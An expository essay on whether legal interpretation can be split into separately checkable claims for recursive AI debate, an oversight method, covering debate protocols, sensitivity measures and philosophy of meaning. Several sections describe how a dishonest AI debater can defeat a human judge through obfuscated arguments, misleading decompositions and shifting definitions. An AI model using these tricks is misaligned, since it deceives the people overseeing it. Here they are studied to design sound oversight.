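# Whether legal interpretation can be split into separately checkable claims

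## Recursive debate, legal interpretation and the question between them

Recursive debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems argue over a claim. One splits the claim into smaller ones, the other picks one of these to dispute, and the first must then defend that one by splitting it again. This continues until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge, and the human's decision on that claim settles the whole debate. Legal interpretation is working out what a legal text means, such as a statute, by-law or constitution. Lawyers learn early to interpret a text by considering the whole of it and its purpose. This seems to be a basic objection to using recursive debate for legal interpretation, because recursive debate depends on splitting arguments into parts.

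### A debate about a park

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method in its general form: two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The recursive version is easiest to follow on an example. "No vehicles in the park" is a stock example in legal philosophy, which H. L. A. Hart discussed in 1961. Imagine that it is clause 2 of a by-law with forty clauses, and that someone asks whether the by-law keeps bicycles out of the park altogether. The first debater (Alice, by the custom of this literature) answers that it does. She offers three subclaims:

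- Clause 2 bans vehicles from the park.
- The word "vehicle" in clause 2 covers bicycles.
- No other clause lets bicycles in.

Under the combining rule that Alice and her opponent, Bob, agreed on beforehand, the main claim stands if all three subclaims are true and falls if any of them is false. Bob has read all forty clauses, and he disputes the last subclaim. To defend it, Alice splits it into two claims, that no clause from 1 to 20 lets bicycles in and that no clause from 21 to 40 does. Bob disputes the second. After four or five more rounds of halving, they reach clause 31, which reads "Bicycles may use the lakeside path in the park until dusk." The judge now has to answer the leaf question, the one that nobody splits further, which is whether clause 31 lets bicycles into the park. She reads that one sentence and answers yes, so Alice loses the debate. The judge has not read the rest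 of the by-law or formed a view on the word "vehicle".

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out a recent version of the rules. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob picks one, and after a fixed number of rounds a human judges the remaining subclaim. Bob can also show that Alice's split is too sensitive, meaning that a few wrong subclaims could overturn the main claim. The rule for combining subclaims need not require all of them to be true. In the running example, a modelling assumption in a social science project counts as justified if a majority of the correct published papers support it, so each paper supplies a subclaim and the combining rule is a majority vote.

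### Why anyone would want this

A patient judge could read forty clauses, but not a thousand pages of statute and several decades of case law. AI systems may soon produce arguments on that scale about many things besides law. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that once a system matches or exceeds human ability on a wide range of tasks, people may be unable to judge its work efficiently, and so unable to reward the right behaviour in training.

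Irving and colleagues answered that the judge does not need the whole argument. The full reason for a conclusion is a tree of every relevant point and counterpoint, which is far too big to show anyone. But a single path through the tree is evidence about all of it if two strong opponents chose the path. They illustrated this with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many there are below half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice and Bob keep halving the range until one number is left, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

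Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained the same idea more simply in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). One debater has a tree of claims in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the second debater is trying to find a flaw but ends at a sound leaf, that should raise confidence in the whole tree.

This reasoning assumes that Bob is good at finding flaws and that the tree represents the argument faithfully. There is already some practical evidence that the second assumption can fail. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, mostly about physics puzzles, with people standing in for the AI systems. A dishonest debater would often break the problem down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but together led to a wrong answer. Searching the leaves doesn't help in such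 cases, because the honest debater has to challenge the way the problem was split.

It is still unclear how well debate works in general. Buhl and colleagues summarised the experiments as of 2025 and reported that debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when there was little or no such gap. A judge who has not read the statute is in the first situation, at least in terms of access to the text, but she may not understand a clause even after she sees it.

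### What courts do when they interpret

Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, define legal interpretation broadly, as any attempt to determine the meaning of a legal text. They also mention a narrower usage, in which interpretation begins only when the meaning is in doubt. The narrower usage fits the disputes that matter here, because debate is needed only when people read a clause differently.

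American courts, which supply most of the examples below, draw on five kinds of material:

- The text. The US Supreme Court concluded that someone who trades a gun for drugs makes "use of a firearm", since the phrase does not cover only use as a weapon.
- The context. A ban on "cars, lorries and other vehicles" probably leaves prams alone, because of the words next to "vehicles".
- The structure. If the ban on vehicles stands in a part of the by-law headed "Motor traffic", its position suggests that bicycles are outside it.
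- The purpose. A ban that exists to keep a park safe for families has little reason to catch a small child's bicycle.
- The canons, which are recognised rules of thumb. One of them holds that to mention some things is to leave out others, so that a law against letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run on fenced land does not apply to turkeys.

The firearm case comes from *Statutory Interpretation*, a 2014 report by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress. The turkey example comes from *A Guide to Reading, Interpreting and Applying Statutes*, a handout for Georgetown law students by Clark, Connolly and colleagues (2026), who warn that a canon often has an opposite. Scholars have studied structure less than the rest. Bogue writes in *Statutory Structure* that the Supreme Court has for decades settled ambiguous provisions by appealing to a statute's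 "structure", "scheme" or "plan", and that scholars have hardly examined what the judges are doing when they argue this way.

Judges disagree about how much each of these should count. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) describes the two main camps. Purposivists give priority to the reading that advances the statute's purpose, and textualists keep mainly to the text. But textualists also read each clause in the context of the whole statute. Justice Antonin Scalia, who led the move back towards the text, called statutory construction "a holistic endeavor". Chief Justice Taney had written in 1850 that "we must not be guided by a single sentence or member of a sentence", and in *King v. Burwell* (2015) the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that courts must read words in their context and with a view to their place in the overall scheme. Because the camps agree on this, the objection to splitting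 a legal text deserves to be taken seriously.

### Interpreting a rule and applying it

Suppose a park officer stops a boy, Tom, on his bicycle. To conclude that Tom has broken the rule, the officer needs to know that "vehicle" includes bicycles and that Tom is riding one. The first is interpretation, which concerns the rule and has the same answer for everybody, and the second is application, which concerns Tom.

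Janeček and Sartor illustrate the difference between interpreting a rule and applying it with expert systems, an older kind of legal software that draws conclusions from rules people have entered. Such a program can ask its user "Is your device a vehicle?", and the user then interprets and applies the rule in a single answer. Or the engineer can add a rule that a bicycle is a vehicle, so that the program asks only whether the device is a bicycle. The engineer has then done the interpreting before any case comes up. Janeček and Sartor also report the standard criticism of this design, which is that an officer left to herself could easily have decided that a small child's bicycle is not a vehicle, but will find it hard to depart from the rule once it is in the system. So the line between interpretation and application is real, but the facts of a case can raise a doubt about meaning that nobody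 had before.

The difference matters for judging any claim that debate "works on law". A debate about Tom may well end in the leaf question of whether his machine has pedals. A judge will answer that correctly, but her answer is no evidence that the disputed part, the meaning of "vehicle", could be split into separately checkable claims.

### Three ways the rest of a text can bear on a clause

The instruction to "read the text as a whole" covers at least three different situations, some of which pose a bigger problem for recursive debate than others.

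Context dependence means that a reader cannot interpret a clause correctly without seeing other parts of the text. For example, if "No vehicles in the park" is followed by a later clause, "'Vehicle' means anything with an engine," someone who misses the later clause may well think bicycles are banned. The dependence runs only one way, because the definition makes sense without the ban. A real example comes from Scalia's (1998) dissent in a case about how much the government owed hospitals for the costs of training doctors. The statute referred to costs "recognized as reasonable". He accepted that the phrase alone could mean costs that the responsible official had already recognised or would recognise in future, but he thought the procedures already in place when Congress enacted the provision ruled out the second reading. The majority disagreed, so judges can see the same surrounding law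 and still draw different conclusions from it.

Mutual dependence, where the right reading of each clause depends on the reading of the other, is harder to deal with. Suppose that one clause reads "Vehicles must keep to the drive" and the next "Play equipment must keep to the lawn", and a girl arrives on a kick scooter. The scooter can be a vehicle or play equipment, but it should not count as both, because she would then have to keep to the drive and the lawn at once. Either choice is consistent, but a judge who is given only one of the clauses needs the answer for the other first. With two clauses, this is easily solved by giving both to one judge as a single subclaim. If twenty clauses depend on each other in this way, the single subclaim covers most of the statute, and the debate saves the judge very little work.

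Weighing means deciding by the combined strength of several considerations when there is no agreed, exact rule for combining them. The by-law "No vehicles in the park" might open with the clause "This by-law exists to keep the park safe and pleasant for families". Ordinary usage is then a reason to count Tom's small bicycle as a vehicle, and the purpose is a reason not to. Janeček and Sartor set out this dispute as a diagram of formal arguments, in which every step is explicit and can be inspected. Tom wins in the diagram because his argument from purpose "is considered to be stronger" than the officer's argument from ordinary language. They point out that one could add a further argument for that ranking, such as that purpose usually prevails over ordinary language. Still, somebody has to supply the ranking, because checking the two arguments separately does not produce it.

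Canons often clash in this way. Clark and colleagues use the example of a statute that gives benefits to "employees, contractors, or volunteers who are injured on duty". One canon applies the final words to volunteers alone, so an uninjured contractor qualifies, while another applies them to the whole list and excludes him. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) cites a Supreme Court decision on each side, one about automatic dialling equipment and one about prior convictions for sexual abuse. Which canon applies depends on punctuation, the structure of the statute, how similar the listed items are, and other such factors, none of which has a set weight. Debaters can agree in advance to use Li and colleagues' majority vote among published papers, but they have no rule as definite for choosing between canons.

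### "Separately" does not mean "without context"

Splitting a legal dispute into subclaims need not remove the context needed to judge them, so the fact that legal texts need context does not by itself show that recursive debate fails on law. A question is checkable separately if the judge can answer it without first deciding the other subclaims in the dispute, even if she has to read a lot of text to do so. This differs from being checkable without context, which means she can answer the question from its own words. For example, if a by-law defines "vehicle", she cannot answer "Does 'vehicle' in clause 2 cover bicycles?" from those words alone, but she can check it separately once the definition is included in the question.

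Debate researchers have allowed for this from the beginning. Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small parts of a text too large for the judge to read, provided the agents cannot lie about what those parts contain. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could quote evidence to support their arguments. Barnes and colleagues have the judge decide who won the final round, but the judge may read earlier rounds to understand what the claims in it mean.

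Barnes and colleagues warned that taking a small piece of an argument out of context is likely to introduce a good deal of ambiguity, which a dishonest debater can exploit. For example, the claim that two primes lie between 5 and 10 is true if 5 counts and false if it doesn't. A debater who counts 5 in both the lower and upper ranges will find five primes up to 10 instead of four. Alice can use the ambiguity of "vehicle" in the same way, reading it broadly when she needs the ban to cover bicycles and narrowly when Bob asks whether it also covers wheelchairs. Barnes and colleagues' remedy was to let Bob question an earlier copy of Alice that doesn't know how the debate continued, and to show the judge any inconsistency.

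Quotation therefore solves much of the problem of context dependence, provided that few passages are needed and Bob can add any that Alice left out. It helps less with mutual dependence, where the judge needs a decision on another clause and not just its wording. It doesn't help with weighing, since a judge can have every relevant passage and still have no rule for combining them. The question is whether a dispute about the meaning of a legal text can be split into subclaims that a judge can check separately, each with the context it needs, and that together settle the dispute under a rule both sides accepted in advance. If a dispute can't be split this way, a further question is which of the three problems prevents it.

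## What debate theory requires of a decomposition

Alice can split her claim about bicycles in many ways, but only some of them make a judge's answer to one small question good evidence about the whole claim. Since 2018, computer scientists have been working out which ones, using computational complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems take. Their definitions are stricter than the everyday idea of breaking a problem down.

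### Subclaims, answers and the combining rule

Li and colleagues set out the definitions most plainly. Start with a main claim, x, and write L(x) for its correct answer, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Alice splits x into n subclaims, y₁ to yₙ, and gives them the answers z₁ to zₙ. The combining rule, M, turns these into an answer to the main claim, M(x, y, z). Whenever M accepts a split, correct answers to the subclaims must produce the correct answer to the main claim:

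if zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i, then M(x, y, z) = L(x).

In the by-law debate, M returns 1 if all three of Alice's subclaims are true and 0 otherwise (a conjunction, or logical AND). M can also reject a split. Suppose Alice had offered only two subclaims, that clause 2 bans vehicles and that "vehicle" covers bicycles. These could both be true while clause 31 let bicycles in, so M should reject the split, and Alice would lose at once. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that M works correctly. They allow M to reject some valid splits that are hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

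Repeatedly splitting a claim produces a decomposition tree, with the main claim at the top, n subclaims below it, and n more below each of those. After d rounds there are nᵈ leaf questions. The debaters build the tree as they go, but they agree on M before they start. The theory treats the human judge as a black box that answers yes or no based only on the question. It also assumes that her answer is correct, which only experiments with real judges can test.

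A usable split therefore has to meet three requirements:

- Correct subclaims settle the main claim, under a rule that both sides accepted in advance.
- The judge can answer each leaf question as posed.
- Sensitivity is low, so a few wrong subclaims cannot overturn the main claim.

The original 2018 theory had no limit on sensitivity. Researchers added one after they found that debaters often cannot locate the flaw in an argument they know is wrong.

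### Why a conjunction is harmless if Bob can find the flaw

If a claim depends on a thousand subclaims and one is false, the claim fails, but a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly miss the false one. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by letting Bob, the opposing debater, choose which subclaim to check. In their prime-counting example, Alice's total is right only if her count is right everywhere in the range, which for numbers of up to 100 binary digits means about 10³⁰ separate facts. But if Bob can always tell which half of the range contains the error, he can halve the range each round and reach the error in about 100 rounds.

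The same is true of the by-law. "No other clause lets bicycles in" is a conjunction of about forty claims, but one run of the debate is enough because Bob already knows about clause 31. The number of clauses hardly matters, because doubling it adds only one round.

Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its work grows at a manageable rate as the question gets longer. They proved that, with perfect play on both sides, debate before such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. If one debater argued unopposed, the judge could check only the problems in NP, where a correct solution is easy to verify once somebody supplies it.

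Debate can also split reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Alice states the conclusion she had reached halfway, and Bob disputes either how she got there or what she did next. A court, for example, might first settle the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", then look at the neighbouring clauses, and then ask whether any doubt remains. Debate can handle this if the result of each stage fits into a few sentences. But if the judge carries forward an overall impression of the by-law that she cannot put into words, Bob has no halfway conclusion to dispute. One way to make the lawyer's objection precise is to say that the difficulty comes less from the number of clauses than from how much the reader has to keep in mind between them.

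### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the proof, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which subclaim is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters often don't know. A dishonest debater could build what they called an obfuscated argument, with a fatal error that was very hard to find even when both sides knew it was there.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but finding them is far harder. Dishonest Alice claims that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but he cannot tell which, because a reliable way of telling would let him factor the number. Alice can split either range again, and Bob still cannot locate the false claim.

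Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, but they gave a method that works much more widely. Suppose the by-law allows bicycles and Alice has to argue that it bans them. She picks a claim that neither debater can settle, such as that the council passed the ban because of collisions. She asserts that claim and adds that, if it is true, the by-law bans bicycles. Together these two statements imply something false, so at least one of them is false. Only one is, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. Bob doesn't know which one to attack, and Alice can split each of them the same way. After five rounds there are 32 claims, one of them false, and Bob has about a 3% chance of picking it.

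"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" describes dishonest arguments with so many steps that the honest debater can't find the flaw. The researchers believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. A judge can't simply distrust long conjunctions, because honest arguments often have the same form. The researchers partly drew up two honest argument trees. Each had about thirty nodes with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater. They concluded that an argument deserves trust only if a random search would find any flaw in it, which is true when the argument is short or when it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

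How much this matters in law depends on what the subclaims are about. Bob can read all of a forty-clause by-law, and if he finds an exception he can quote it. He has a harder task when the subclaims concern what a legislature intended or which of two lines of cases is better reasoned, because he may have good grounds for thinking Alice's conclusion wrong without being able to say where she went wrong. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers that they could not defend in a reasonable time by steps a layperson can verify. An experienced lawyer's sense that a reading "doesn't fit the statute" may be knowledge of this kind.

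### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) shifts the job of finding a mistake from Bob to Alice. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim, but Bob, the estimator, now gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of choosing one to dispute. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward grows with the size of his error.

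An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, one of them false, with neither debater knowing which. Bob gives each a one in ten chance of being false. Alice then picks a subclaim, most likely a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice gains very little from such small errors, so hiding a flaw from both debaters stops being a winning strategy.

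However, Bob can do the same to an honest argument. If a true claim needs all ten subclaims to hold, a small doubt about each adds up to a large doubt about the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her split is stable. A split is ρ-stable if the combining rule magnifies errors by a factor of at most ρ, so when each answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main answer has a probability of at most ρε of changing. (Their first version defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem.) A correct argument that has no stable split loses because the protocol cannot distinguish it from a false one, but an honest Bob can still beat bad arguments on average.

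Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that ρ should be small in legal arguments and empirical science, because the truth there depends on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They give no support for the claim about law, and their worked example is about whether most studies show that a drug works. The claim about law is plausible for a question such as how people ordinarily used a word, where each newspaper sentence adds a little evidence. It is less plausible for the by-law debate, where one overlooked exception defeats the whole argument.

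### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues cover the same class of problems with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question and not just on average. Alice commits to an answer for every subclaim. Bob then calculates the sensitivity of her split, and she loses if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and he never has to know which subclaims are true.

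The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, works as follows. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the answer to the main claim. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and keep the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is the sensitivity:

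ρ = min (t₁ + … + tₙ), where the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's main claim is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the result. The weights tᵢ in this block sum to at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a wrong subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to pick a wrong subclaim at each of d levels, so one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

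If Alice says that all n subclaims in a conjunction are true, any single error changes the result, so each subclaim needs a weight of 1 and ρ = n. In a majority vote where Alice says that two thirds of the subclaims are true, she would have to be wrong about a sixth of all the subclaims to change the result. That is a quarter of the ones she relies on, so ρ = 4, however many subclaims there are. The margin also affects ρ. If Alice says that only 50 of 99 subclaims are true, one error overturns the majority, and Bob has to check all 50.

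In a debate about whether "vehicle" in the park by-law covers electric scooters, Alice could argue that six conditions all hold: the word covers machines with motors, it covers machines without seats, it is not limited to machines built for roads, no definition excludes scooters, no other clause admits them, and no amendment has changed any of this. If each condition depends on six more, then ρ = 6 at both levels, and one run catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/36. To reach a 95% chance of catching it, the debaters need 107 runs, the smallest k for which 1 − (35/36)ᵏ is at least 0.95.

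Alternatively, the debaters could list nine considerations, such as dictionaries, everyday speech, the heading and the purpose of the ban, and agree beforehand that five are enough. Alice claims six. The result changes only if at least two of her six are wrong, so a weight of ½ on each suffices, and ρ = 3. If each consideration depends on nine more in the same way, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/9, and 26 runs are enough.

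| | Six conditions, all needed | Nine considerations, five needed, six claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at each level (ρ) | 6 | 3 |
| Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one run | 1/36 | 1/9 |
| Runs for a 95% chance | 107 | 26 |
| Leaf questions in the whole tree | 36 | 81 |

Random selection does poorly on a conjunction, as the last row shows. The judge would answer 107 questions, one per run, when the whole tree has only 36 leaf questions. With nine considerations, she saves about two thirds of the work. The saving grows with depth. A third level would bring the tree to 729 leaves but the number of runs only to 80.

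A better protocol would not solve the problem with the conjunction. Li and colleagues prove that if the leaf questions are all different and the judge is a black box, the number of answers any reliable method needs from her is proportional to ρᵈ. For the six-condition tree, their formula gives at least 33 answers for 95% reliability. The proof assumes that Bob can learn what the judge would say only by asking her. If he already knows which condition is false, as he does with clause 31, he can go directly to that condition.

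The limit on sensitivity is presented as natural because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong. But in law, this fragility often comes from the text rather than the person arguing. If the by-law contains a single exception for scooters, the ban does not cover them, however many other clauses support applying it.

The requirements are also hard to meet together in legal disputes. When lawyers have a definite combining rule, it tends to be a conjunction, which has high sensitivity. When they argue from many considerations, sensitivity may be low, but they have no agreed rule. The example with nine considerations works only because the debaters chose a threshold of five. M can be any rule, so they could also give purpose three votes and the heading only one. But M has to produce the correct answer, and five out of nine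 doesn't become the right legal test because Alice and Bob agree on it. The most promising kind of legal debate is therefore one about a conjunction in which Bob can find the false condition himself.

### Leaf questions whose answers depend on each other

In the formal model, each leaf question has one correct answer, whatever happens elsewhere in the debate. The kick scooter example from the previous section doesn't fit this model, because whether the scooter counts as a vehicle depends on whether it counts as play equipment.

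Barnes and Christiano ran into a similar difficulty with probabilities. Bob may be sure that claims A and B are not both true without knowing which is false. If he gives each 50%, he leaves out what he knows. They made each answer conditional on the earlier ones, so that Bob gives A 50% and gives B 0% if A is true. In the scooter case, the second question becomes "If the scooter is a vehicle, is it also play equipment?", which the judge can answer as posed. She still has no basis for answering the first question, because either answer leads to a consistent set of readings. Conditional questions let her test whether a set of readings is consistent, but give her no way to choose between two consistent sets.

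### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worry that Alice could define the same term differently in different subclaims. Her argument would then look valid when it isn't, and a judge who sees only the leaves might not notice. Lawyers guard against a similar problem by presuming that a word keeps one meaning throughout a text (the presumption of consistent usage).

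Barnes and colleagues described this use of ambiguity in general terms. Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y. X has two readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y, and one that implies Y but is false. For example, let X be "A bicycle is a vehicle" and Y be "The by-law bans bicycles", and suppose the by-law defines a vehicle as anything with an engine. If Bob disputes X, Alice cites a dictionary. If he disputes that X implies Y, she replies that clause 2 bans anything the by-law defines as a vehicle. Alice wins whichever claim Bob disputes, even though her argument is wrong.

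Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob questions an earlier copy of Alice. Here he asks the copy which sense of "vehicle" she meant. They let him ask about ten times and choose which answer to quote. If the copy consistently gives the dictionary sense, Bob disputes the step from X to Y. If it consistently gives the by-law's sense, he disputes X. If its answers vary, he shows the judge the contradiction. For human debaters, who can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

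In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, because Bob can ask about details of a position that is too long for the judge to read. This might help with the reader's overall impression of a statute, provided Alice can answer specific questions about it. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, though they thought an evasive enough debater might still defeat it. The judge can't just penalise vagueness, since honest debaters are sometimes vague too. This is a particular problem in law, where an honest Alice may be unable to define words such as "reasonable" in advance.

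The newer protocols don't include cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this about prover-estimator debate and hope that later protocols will combine the two, but Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't include it either. The protocols that best protect against obfuscated arguments therefore let Alice change what a word means, which is a serious gap when the dispute is about the meaning of words.

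### When different judges answer different leaves

The black box also has to be one judge, or at least a group that answers consistently. Kornhauser and Sager, two American legal scholars, studied what happens when a court of several judges votes on each issue separately, a problem now called the doctrinal paradox. Suppose that three judges agree that the by-law bans bicycles if "vehicle" covers them and no other clause lets them in, but disagree about whether those two conditions hold:

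| | "Vehicle" covers bicycles | No other clause lets them in | The by-law bans bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, so the combining rule gives a ban, but two of the three judges think there is no ban. If the first leaf goes to Judge 2 and the second to Judge 3, Alice wins both runs even though both judges reject her conclusion. Every judge is consistent and accepts the combining rule. Debaters who use a panel therefore need to agree beforehand whether the correct answer is determined by its votes on the conditions or by its vote on the result.

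## Philosophical arguments about whether a clause has a meaning of its own

A good deal of twentieth-century philosophy supports lawyers who say that nobody can read a clause on its own. Some philosophers argued that a word gets its meaning from sentences, some that a sentence gets its meaning from a whole language, and some that nobody can test one belief apart from the rest. If a clause had no meaning of its own in the strongest of these senses, a judge who saw only that clause and a few quoted passages would have nothing to check. But the arguments rule out very different things, and most of them are more compatible with recursive debate than they seem.

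### Compositionality and the context principle

Most linguists and philosophers who study meaning start from the principle of compositionality. It holds that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with the way grammar joins them, fix the meaning of the whole expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives a formal version. For every grammatical rule F that builds an expression from parts e₁ to eₖ, there is a rule G that builds its meaning from theirs:

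m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)), where m(e) is the meaning of e.

In "Caesar conquered Gaul", F joins the name "Caesar" to "conquered Gaul", and G makes the sentence true if Caesar is one of the people who conquered Gaul. G combines meanings in roughly the way that the combining rule in a debate combines subclaims.

The main argument for compositionality is that people understand sentences they have never encountered. The encyclopedia's example is a sentence about a book thief who steals short books before long ones because they fit better in large coats. Every English speaker understands it at once, whereas somebody has to explain a new word such as "lugubrious" to them. The best explanation seems to be that speakers know the words and the rules for combining them, and work out the sentence's meaning from these.

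Compositionality gives recursive debate only limited help. Grammar joins words into sentences, but no rule of grammar joins clause 2 of a by-law to clause 31, so compositionality provides no rule for getting from the meanings of forty clauses to what the by-law requires. The principle also rules out very little by itself. The linguist Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that one can make almost any assignment of meanings compositional by choosing different grammatical rules. *Compositionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that the principle doesn't specify what the parts are, so one can treat a fixed phrase such as "a lot of" as a single unit. A lawyer who insists on reading a phrase as a whole can therefore accept compositionality and disagree with her opponent only about where the phrase splits.

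The German logician Gottlob Frege also held the context principle, that words have meaning only within a complete sentence. People learn "four" from sentences like "Jupiter has four moons", rather than on its own. If Frege was right, a judge can't properly answer a leaf question about an isolated word, such as whether "vehicle" covers bicycles, so the question should quote the sentence the word comes from.

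The two principles are compatible if "fix" doesn't mean "come first". A rectangle's length and width fix its area, and its area and length fix its width. In the same way, the meanings of words can fix the meanings of sentences, while the meanings of all the sentences containing a word can fix the meaning of that word.

### Quine on testing beliefs together

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) attacked the idea that each statement about the world has its own set of experiences that would support or undermine it. Quine argued, roughly, that people can predict an experience from a statement only with the help of other statements. When the prediction fails, at least one statement in the group must be false, but the failure doesn't show which. People can keep any statement they like if they change enough of the others, and in an extreme case they can plead hallucination. Quine concluded that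 people can test statements against experience only as a body, and that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science".

Quine was writing about factual statements, whereas a clause in a by-law is an order or a permission, so his argument applies to law only by analogy, though the analogy is fair. Suppose Alice reads the by-law as banning bicycles, and Bob cites clause 31, which allows them on the lakeside path. Alice could give up her reading. She could also say that clause 31 is an exception to a ban that otherwise stands, that it covers only bicycles people are pushing, or that it is a drafting mistake. If none of these responses were better than the others, leaf questions would have no correct answers of their own. Bob would then be worse off than he is against an obfuscated argument, which contains a false subclaim even though nobody can find it.

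Quine thought people are less free than this in practice. If an experience conflicted with the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, people would give up that belief and a few related ones, because they tend to disturb their whole system of beliefs as little as possible. A park lawyer does the same when she treats clause 31 as an exception and leaves the other clauses as they were. Li and colleagues' protocol also helps, since Alice commits to her answers in advance and can't change other answers afterwards to absorb a conflict. But finding the reading that disturbs the by-law least requires comparing readings of the whole by-law. When two readings disturb it about equally, an answer about clause 31 alone won't decide between them.

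### Davidson on meaning within a language

Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, extended Frege's principle from the sentence to the language:

1. What a sentence means depends on its structure and its parts.
2. People understand each part only by abstracting from all the sentences that contain it.
3. So one can give the meaning of any sentence only by giving the meaning of every sentence in the language.

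The judge already speaks English, so she can separately check the subclaims that Alice and Bob dispute. Her knowledge of the language is a very large context, but it isn't one of those subclaims. If she had to see the whole language before she could answer a question, no leaf would be small enough for her to check.

Davidson himself tested holistic theories one sentence at a time. He thought a theory of meaning for a language should state when each sentence is true, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The theory can then be tested by picking some sentences and checking whether what it states about them is correct. He thought the hard part was building a theory that comes close to working, after which "anyone can tell whether it is right".

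He also saw that one correct result proves little. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct, because both are true, but it is a poor guide to what "snow is white" means. A theory that produced this result would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the language. The same is true of legal definitions. If Alice defines a vehicle as anything with wheels, she classifies cars and lorries correctly, and her mistake appears only when somebody asks about wheeled suitcases. This is a reason to let Bob choose the test cases, as recursive debate does.

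### The hermeneutic circle

Scholars of scripture and ancient literature met a related problem long before Davidson. A reader needs some grasp of the whole text to understand a passage, but can grasp the whole only through its passages, so neither can come first. Friedrich Schleiermacher discussed this problem in the early nineteenth century, and Hans-Georg Gadamer made it central to *Truth and Method* (1960). Taken strictly, it would make every clause depend on every other, and a judge could never answer one leaf question without having answered all the others.

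Yet readers do come to understand whole books. On Gadamer's account, they start with an expectation about the whole, read a passage, correct the expectation and read on, until the parts and the whole agree. A judge in a debate needn't repeat this work if Alice can state the result, because an interpretation, a bit like a crossword, is easier to check than to produce. For example, if Alice says that the by-law keeps motor traffic out of the park and merely regulates everything else, the judge can check whether clause 31 fits that description.

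More than one reading may fit. A judge can check each clause against Alice's account of the by-law, find no conflict, and still not know whether Bob's account would also fit. Gadamer also thought that readers bring assumptions from their own time and never fully escape them, so two careful judges might reach different readings. The hermeneutic circle is therefore a bigger problem for the assumption that only one reading will pass than for checking a reading.

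### Dworkin on fit and justification

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the version that bears most directly on courts, in *Law's Empire* (1986). He held that to interpret a practice is to show it in its best light. A reading of the law must therefore fit enough of the existing statutes and decisions, and justify them by showing that they follow from attractive moral principles. He added that a government should treat its citizens according to one coherent set of principles, so the principles behind one law have to agree with those behind the others. What a clause requires then depends on the best justification of the law as a whole. Dworkin imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, who could work this out.

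If Dworkin was right, the combining rule fails first. One reading of the by-law may fit the clauses slightly better while another rests on a better principle, and he gave no exact rule for weighing fit against principle. The judge has to weigh the two, looking well beyond the by-law to do so. Leaf questions also become harder to isolate, because a judge can't tell which principle is more attractive by looking at clause 31.

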